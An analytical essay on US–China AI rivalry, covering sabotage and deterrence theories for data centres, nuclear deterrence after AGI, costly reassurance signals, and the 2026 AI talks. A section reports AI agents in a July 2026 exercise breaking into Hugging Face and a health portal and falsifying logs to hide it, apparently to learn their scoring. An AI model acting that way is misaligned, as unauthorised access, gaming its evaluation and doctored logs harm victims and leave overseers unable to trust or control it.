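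Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the possible attacks as a ladder. Spies first learn what the rival is building. Hackers or bribed employees then tamper with the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Developers might not notice the sabotage, because the results of training runs are hard to predict. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Higher up the ladder are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

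They also think data centres are almost impossible to defend. No data centre above ground can be protected from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Engineers would struggle to cool or enlarge it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Once built, it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

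"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments would have to work to keep the stalemate stable. It wants them to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. It also proposes putting the largest data centres far from cities and having governments promise not to fortify them, much as Washington and Moscow limited missile defences in 1972. Inspectors could confirm that a site was serving customers rather than training a dangerous AI system. The inspectors might themselves be AI systems that report only whether the site complies, so that no foreigner sees the owner's secrets.

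But covert sabotage is hard to use as a deterrent, because a threat deters only a rival who knows about it. A government can't reveal a hidden way into a data centre's network, since the owner would then close it. If developers mistake sabotage for bad luck, it slows them down but doesn't warn them to stop. The threat that is supposed to prevent a race must therefore come mainly from visible attacks, which are also the most likely to start a war.

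### Finding the target and hitting it

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher who had criticised MAIM in an earlier essay with two colleagues, calls the threat not credible. It argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. AI research becomes automated gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike, and Delaney points out that a government could add computing power in steps each too small to provoke a response.

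Delaney, drawing partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, gives two answers to the problem of thresholds. First, an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia is more careful with its jets because it doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down. Second, attackers would start with minor sabotage, from which the other side would learn that it had gone too far. These are good answers when progress is gradual and as easy to see as a jet on radar. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to react, but China might miss a sudden breakthrough in algorithms. Many influential people there also doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

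The main answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that a threat of sabotage gives rivals leverage to demand inspections. That is plausible between governments that already believe the threat, but it doesn't explain how they come to believe it.

Even with good intelligence, an attacker needs targets it can destroy. The RAND researcher says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney responds that AI computing is currently concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to damage. They disagree partly because they have different aims in mind. Closing down a whole industry would take hundreds of strikes, but a few hackers might be enough to delay one training run. The American lead is perhaps two or three months, so a six-month delay could put China ahead. It wouldn't prevent superintelligence, though, and the Americans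 could use those six months to attack Chinese data centres.

Such an exchange might still suit the country that is behind. Mueller compares it to a chess player who gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. A threat to destroy the attacker's AI in return is therefore a weak deterrent against a country that is losing the race, and the leader would have to threaten something more valuable. Mueller thinks such a threat would work against large, open attacks, because both countries have nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces. It would work less well against small attacks, especially if nobody could prove who was responsible. But sabotage that is easy to hide probably does less damage.

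Even a small attack could escalate. Data centres used for AI also serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, so the victim may see an attack on an AI project as an attack on its economy. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reduce this danger by building in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people. Mueller mentions the opposite option of putting likely targets near civilians, which would make retaliation more credible and an attack less tempting. Which is wiser depends on whether attacks will happen anyway, in which case remote sites are better.

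Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as its inventors describe. The first two imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage, though much of that could be hacking. These are one researcher's guesses, and he had earlier co-written an article arguing that mutual sabotage of AI probably wouldn't work. He also treats the steps as mostly independent, while acknowledging that China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back hard.

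A country that is behind may also prefer theft to attack. Delaney notes that if Chinese spies could copy American models throughout a period of rapid progress, no large gap would open and China would have no need to attack, unless it lacked the chips to use them. Better protection against theft makes a lasting American lead possible, which could give China a motive to attack. Someone who wants MAIM to work therefore has a reason to oppose the strictest security, as Delaney observes, though anyone worried about hackers selling models to criminals would still not want weak security.

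### Nuclear deterrence after AGI

All this assumes that the country left behind would be at the winner's mercy. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a nuclear power would not be. AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence only if it let its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack, or stop almost every weapon that survived, and Fearon considers both unlikely.

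Nobody can rehearse a disarming attack, so thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt. Suppose the target has 300 hidden weapons and each has a 99% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is about 5%. Even at 99.9% each, the chance that at least one survives is roughly one in four. Real failures are not independent, and an attacker might disable many weapons through one flaw in their communications. Fearon answers that the defender can disconnect those systems from outside networks, add decoys, and decide at random where to move its launchers. Better computers would not let the attacker predict random choices that are kept secret.

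He thinks a perfect defence is even harder to build, because bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a desperate government could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

In Fearon's view, nuclear weapons therefore weaken the link between wealth and security. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and 7% of America's, yet neither could safely invade it. He compares conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the larger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A much richer opponent can lose if it cares less about the outcome. On this view, a Chinese leader who watched America build AGI would have to worry about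 trade, influence and perhaps disputed islands, but would not have the main reason for a desperate attack, which is fear of invasion.

Rendall and colleagues object that an artificial superintelligence might do things nobody can anticipate, and they compare people discussing its limits to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had partly addressed this by pointing out that if AGI can do literally anything, the only policy worth discussing is destroying all work on it everywhere. His argument is more convincing for AI that is still limited by factories, sensors and the need to test equipment than for a superintelligence that isn't. But as Mueller stresses, a technically impossible attack can still cause a war if the intended victim believes it could work.

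### The follower or the leader

Amadori and co-authors make the bleakest prediction. In their model, the superpowers race with heavy state support and the leader's advantage keeps growing. If the followers can see or predict how far the leader has got, they eventually realise that waiting weakens their position and attack the leader's programme, which starts a very destructive war. If they can do neither, the race continues until someone gains a decisive advantage or loses control of the technology. The group is less sure what would happen if progress stalled before AI could do most of the research.

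Visibility has the opposite effect in MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to see more of each other's work because they expect a leader who knows that rivals are watching to hold back. In the Amadori model, the leader continues anyway, and visibility only helps the follower decide when to strike. Both assume that superintelligence means total defeat for those without it. They differ on whether the leader would stop when threatened, and neither group has direct evidence about that.

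Burdette and Demelash (2025) are much less alarmed. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, they examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the leader may be more likely to attack than the follower. The finding about monopolies also appears in a retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

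A state that expects to lose its lead may have reason to attack while it is still ahead. Suppose a country that already has AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war at a cost of 0.1, and expects its chance to fall to 50% once its rival catches up. Fighting is then worth 8.0 to it and waiting only 4.6. A follower with an even chance of winning and a high cost of war has much less to gain from attacking. The leader's reason to attack no longer holds if the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If that raises the cost of war to 1.5, fighting is worth −6 and waiting 1.

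The low estimate of war is compatible with Delaney's higher estimate of sabotage. His list of hostile actions starts with cyberattacks, which he notes governments already treat as normal. Missile strikes on a rival's civilian companies are far outside current practice. Both forecasts could be right if China and America hacked each other's training runs for years without any armed attack.

The likelihood of war also depends on what leaders believe about AI. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues write that superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and that officials who dismiss it as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it. They also find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something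 that looks harmless. But this complacency shouldn't be encouraged, because it may also lead officials to ignore the danger of AI that escapes control.

As Import AI points out, people who warn governments about superintelligence face a dilemma. Officials who take the warning seriously may prepare sensibly, or they may decide they have to strike first. Their response depends largely on which warning they hear, because only the danger of losing control also gives the leading country a reason to stop. A Chinese official who took Trump's slogan about winning AI literally would have more reason to fear American success than one who had read the Genesis Mission's budget.

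Rendall and colleagues don't regard disbelief as a permanent safeguard. They think the superpowers might risk nuclear war to prevent a decisive advantage, as Washington did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, especially if it became obvious that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself. Mueller suggests that Beijing might stay calm even then, because it may be content to let America develop the technology first, copy the results, and put them to better use. That fits what Chinese planners have said and funded since 2017 much better than a secret plan to bomb American data centres would.

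### What governments did about the bomb

Nuclear programmes offer the closest historical evidence, since governments have often believed that a rival's first bomb would transform the balance of power. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) statistically analysed cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They found that states were more inclined to attack when they felt highly threatened by the country seeking the bomb. Earlier violent conflict between the two states, a very autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb, and widely differing foreign policies all increased that sense of threat.

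The United States could see all three factors in China. The two countries fought each other in Korea and disagree about much of Asia. So the study gives some support to the worry that the United States might attack Chinese AI, at least if Americans came to see it as comparable to a nuclear weapon. But the study also counts plans that nobody carried out, and the most relevant cases are among those that did not lead to war.

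The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but Washington didn't attack. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but again held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, and also decided against it. Burdette and Demelash find that a monopolist is the most likely attacker, but the one great power that held such a monopoly let it end without attacking. The United States had few bombs for much of that time, though, and didn't expect a Soviet one so soon, so it may not have realised how quickly its advantage was disappearing.

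The countries whose nuclear sites were attacked were weaker and had no bomb. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had already been the target of the Stuxnet cyberattack. The record suggests that governments will use sabotage quite readily and will bomb when the target can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. A middle power that tried to build superintelligence in secret would have more to fear than China or America.

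AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make the comparison uncertain. A uranium enrichment plant has few uses, so an attacker can be fairly sure what it is destroying, whereas a data centre that trains a frontier model may be used to serve customers a month later. Bombing is also a poor way to destroy a finished model, because someone can copy it to another site. On the other hand, less was at stake in the nuclear cases. A first bomb let a country deter its enemies, but it did not make every other country's weapons useless. Leaders who expect superintelligence to do that may not show the restraint that past leaders did.

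### Taiwan and wars about other things

AI might cause a war even if no state decides to attack an AI programme. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. American AI runs in hundreds of data centres spread across a continent, but only a few factories in Taiwan could supply the next generation of chips. A state that wanted to slow American AI could stop those factories' exports with a blockade, without firing at the United States.

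American export controls may leave Beijing with less to lose from shutting down Taiwan's chip factories if they already prevent China from buying the best chips made there. But a shutdown would take effect slowly, because chips already installed would keep running. It would matter to a government that expected superintelligence in five years, but would do little to stop a project six months from completion. Beijing would also do enormous damage to its own trade and risk war with America, so the chips are more likely to add to the existing dispute over Taiwan than to start a new one.

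A war that began for other reasons could lead to attacks on a rival's AI industry. Mueller notes that in a conflict over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions. Delaney thinks attacks on data centres in America would seem less outlandish once America and China were fighting over Taiwan. By then the main barrier, the fear of starting a war between nuclear powers, would be gone. Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, using drones it had smuggled deep into Russia, shows that a country already at war may strike far inside a nuclear power's territory.

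A damaged data centre is therefore not evidence that the attacker feared superintelligence. This matters particularly in the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates is building part of the Stargate programme close to several of the world's most active conflicts. An enemy might strike a data centre there because it carries military or banking services, because an American company owns it, or to frighten foreign investors. Armies have attacked telephone exchanges and power stations for similar reasons. Fear of AI power would be a more convincing explanation if the attacker chose sites that train frontier models, struck during an important training run, or offered to stop in return for limits on AI development.

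Preparing for damage is useful whatever the motive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than as a plan for winning. Spare capacity in several places gives an attacker less to gain and, unlike new missiles, doesn't threaten anyone. It is expensive, though, and Mueller warns that defences with a few weak points may achieve little, because an attacker will target those. He also considers reassuring the rival so that it is less inclined to attack, which would cost less if the rival believed it. But a country that leaves its data centres exposed to prove it means no harm can't also protect them as well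 as possible.

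## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

A country can show that it means no harm by leaving its data centres exposed, and Patell and Guest (2026) look for other ways in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They worry that a rival such as China might attack American AI because it expects the United States to use AI to end the rival's existence as an independent state, which they call "trampling". They aren't sure that AI will ever make trampling possible, but fear of it could still lead a government to go to war. Their paper discusses what the United States could do beforehand to calm that fear, and it offers a standard for judging the promises that the United States and China made to each other in 2026.

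### What would reassure a rival

A government can promise not to trample a rival even if it intends to, so Patell and Guest look for "costly signals", which are promises backed by something the government would hate to lose. The United States could, for example, keep many AI chips in a country over which it has little control. American companies would still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked a rival.

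The chips are a good signal because America loses them only if it breaks its word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to any American government, and that an aggressive one would gain another 100 by crushing its rivals later. If America makes a gesture that loses it 8 whatever it does afterwards, Beijing can't tell which kind of government it faces, because either kind would give up 8, the peaceful one to gain 10 and the aggressive one to gain 110. If America instead makes a deposit that it forfeits only by attacking, a peaceful government loses nothing, and an aggressive one is deterred from attacking as long as the deposit is worth more than 100.

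A "foreclosure guarantee" goes further by removing the ability to trample, so the rival doesn't have to guess what Washington wants. One possibility is the "active shield", which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. States already fit nuclear weapons with locks that stop individuals from launching them without authorisation, but the armed forces as a whole can still fire them.

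The rival also has to be able to verify the guarantee. Beijing would need to know that the American systems it could inspect had the restriction, and that America had no secret systems without it. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking most of the large computers in the United States, which no American government is likely to allow soon.

Both kinds of measure have to keep working after AI has changed the balance of power. An America with powerful AI might be rich enough to accept the loss of its chips abroad, or strong enough to take them back by force. The host country could plan to destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, so that America would have to strike China and the host at the same moment. That would be harder, but a country able to disarm China might manage it.

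Intentions may also change, either because a new president takes office or because a sitting president wants more once more is achievable. A law can outlast a president's good intentions, so Patell and Guest suggest legally requiring presidents to consult Congress before using force against another state. Congress would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. That definition might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

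Reassurance might sway real rivals because they are not certain that America will gain a decisive advantage and use it. It looks weak against a rival who is. Suppose Chinese officials see a 40% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America would get it, and a 50% chance that America would then use it against China. These invented figures multiply to a 10% risk. If reassurance lowers the last figure to 20%, the risk falls to 4%, which might be enough to prevent a Chinese attack even though America has given up no capability.

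Diplomats can contribute to that, but Patell and Guest class private assurances as "cheap talk" because an aggressive government can give them as easily as a peaceful one. They still think regular meetings are useful, because officials can negotiate commitments that an aggressive government would find harder to make, and may notice if the other side's aims are changing.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

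American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy on its own in 2022, so the agreement did not require it to change anything. The agreement also covered only the decision to launch, so both countries could still use AI in the warning systems that would inform that decision.

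Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the first of their three meetings that year. In September their officials held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). VOA reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng also talked that month about an emergency line for either government to warn the other when AI had caused serious trouble. The trade consultations were a convenient place to discuss AI because officials were already on their eighth round, but either government can now delay work on AI accidents to get its way on tariffs.

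Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. American officials announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). At the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

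Afterwards, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, but they disagreed about terminology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". It called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's foreign ministry called them the China–US AI Dialogue. The announcement from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also used only the term "artificial intelligence". Trump claimed in November that Xi liked his term, but the Chinese account of their meeting that month still had Xi talking about AI.

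The choice of the word "superintelligence" hardly matters for a hotline, because a hospital that has lost its computers needs help whatever the software responsible is called. It would matter a great deal in an agreement to limit development. The US government now uses the word for any AI, so a promise not to build superintelligence could be read as banning nearly all existing AI or none of it.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times'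 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The incident mechanism was still not working in mid-November. Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that communication had relied largely on senior officials contacting each other directly, according to VOA.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard together against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The following week Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA points out that the governments did not mention this agreement in any written statement they released after the talks. The main source for it is therefore one American minister. Xi's published remark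 is consistent with the agreement but doesn't confirm it, because he was speaking about AI in general.

In Shenzhen, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. Generals and lawyers on both sides would have had to decide what a new sentence about AI and the armed forces meant.

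Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence might be "too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found that the trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking. The two governments had scheduled a round of the AI dialogue for November, but the month's public results were spoken remarks like these. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

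### A break-in that nobody ordered

Much of the urgency behind the incident channel comes from a safety exercise in July 2026, when nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done (VOA, citing Reuters). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the exercise would be scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health data portal.

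Neither OpenAI nor any government had ordered the break-in at Hugging Face. Until then, most official worries about a rival's AI had concerned its deliberate use. The break-in gave both governments a danger they could discuss without conceding anything in their competition. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

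Washington would find it especially hard to persuade Beijing that a company had acted alone. Patell and Guest cite research on the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state, so they might well assume that the NSA was behind 700 AI agents in a Chinese power company's network.

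A government can share over a hotline only what it knows. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, American officials would have truthfully denied any knowledge of the attack for those four days. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Washington has told companies to report incidents but does not yet legally require it.

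Commentators also disagree about what the channel should cover. Triolo would start with any AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects officials to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Triolo's threshold is better for preventing misunderstandings, because a victim might mistake an intrusion that has done no damage yet for preparation for war. But it would produce many more calls, and each would reveal something about a company's models or the caller's ability to control them.

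After July, a government that deliberately hacked its rival could also call and plausibly blame runaway agents. The rival would want to see the logs, but the agents at Hugging Face had tried to falsify theirs, so even an innocent government might have no reliable evidence to offer. The channel would work better if technical staff on both sides already knew each other and had agreed which records to preserve. Triolo suggests giving the job to existing AI safety institutes or to new regulators.

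These incidents support only a modest version of the loss-of-control view. The agents did things nobody wanted, but OpenAI could still contain them, while the stronger version of the view concerns a system that no government could contain. Officials can therefore want a hotline without believing in that larger danger. Trump's positions were consistent when he called an AI takeover a hoax in mid-September and agreed to the incident channel less than two weeks later.

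### Competing while they talk

Two days before he received Xi in the White House, Trump told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. At the November press conference where he announced joint guardrails, he said "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). He seems to object mainly to outsiders making rules for American companies. An arrangement between the two leading countries is easier for him to accept, since he can drop it whenever he likes and it confirms that everyone else is far behind. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow the talks.

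Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent said much the same in public, adding that cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking an edge. To Beijing, this can look like a request to help make America's lead safe. Beijing's objections to the chip-rental rule, just before the Shenzhen meeting, are consistent with that interpretation.

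Chinese officials had a similar reaction to Dario Amodei's September statement, in which he called for a slower pace but did not want China to overtake America. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that narratives of threat and hostile competition hindered the global governance of AI and benefited nobody, according to a BBC report relayed by the Ukrainian site 24tv.ua. He had a point, because a country in second place that agrees to slow down while the leader stays ahead gives up its chance of catching up and gets only a promise in return. But China also has its own reasons to dislike talk of threats, which Washington uses to justify the chip controls. At a BRICS summit in India, Xi proposed a community for developing open AI models, which would suit China because its companies release the most open models.

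Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that the two countries can agree on. He argues that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. In the game models, a government in that position loses a lot by holding back alone. Chang Jun Yan, who teaches at a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks a deal to slow down is almost impossible, because both governments now treat AI as a foundation of national security.

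Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close links to China's security ministry, has proposed a smaller step, a shared vocabulary of AI risk. This is a sensible place to start, because the two governments cannot agree on the name of their own dialogue and nobody has published a definition of an incident. A precedent is the glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2015, which China had taken the lead in preparing. A list of AI terms would not limit models, just as the glossary did not limit weapons, but it would make it harder for one side to sign a promise and later claim to have meant something else. That may be why governments that want to keep their options open tend to leave out the terms that are hardest to define.

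### What the promises cost

Patell and Guest wrote about America reassuring its rivals, but their test applies equally well to Chinese promises. A commitment is more reassuring if it would burden a government with bad intentions, and if the other side can tell whether it is being kept. The test doesn't cover whether the commitment also slows anyone's AI development.

| Commitment | Expensive to keep? | Can the other side check? | Does it limit development? |
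|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch (2024) | Hardly | No | No |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Hardly | Yes, by turning up | No |
| Incident channel | Somewhat, because reports expose weaknesses | Only when the victim discovers the incident | No |
| Exchange of testing methods (expected, not agreed) | Somewhat, if the methods reveal what models can do | In part, by trying the methods | No |
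| Humans involved in military decisions | Perhaps, in speed | Hardly | No, only use |
| "Joint guardrails" | Nobody can say without a text | The same | Possibly |

The understanding on military decisions could become the most disadvantageous of these to keep, because an army that waits for a human to approve each strike may lose to one that doesn't. The Chinese army in particular wants AI for its speed. This advantage also gives each side a reason to cheat, and satellite images can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just pressed a button. Bessent said that AI should not independently authorise "major" operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough.

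Even perfect compliance would do little to ease the fear that Patell and Guest describe, because the rule protects both countries against a war that a machine starts by mistake, but not against one that the other's leader wants. A president who personally ordered an AI-enabled strike to disarm China, for example, would have kept a human involved in the decision.

None of the commitments limits how fast either country may build more capable models, how much computing power it may use or what abilities it may develop. The guardrails might do so one day, but intentions can change quickly. Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails in September and promised some eight weeks later. Beijing has no reason to think that his next change will also favour guardrails, and a Chinese promise would not bind Xi if China took the lead.

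Trump could have sent a costly signal on only one point, and there he moved in the opposite direction. Patell and Guest's deposit of chips requires American companies to run large data centres in places Washington doesn't control. Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, in the same remarks in which he announced the guardrails. He was thinking about investment and jobs and probably had no view on the deposit idea, but keeping data centres at home leaves a rival with fewer American chips to hold hostage.

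Messages that commit the sender to nothing can still prevent some wars. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington wants Beijing to know the truth and Beijing wants to know it too, so Beijing can believe an honest message without a guarantee. The incident channel could help in such cases if the two governments agree on what counts as an incident and each staffs the channel with someone who can read a log. It can't establish whether a government means to use a decisive advantage, because a peaceful leader and an aggressive one would send the same message.
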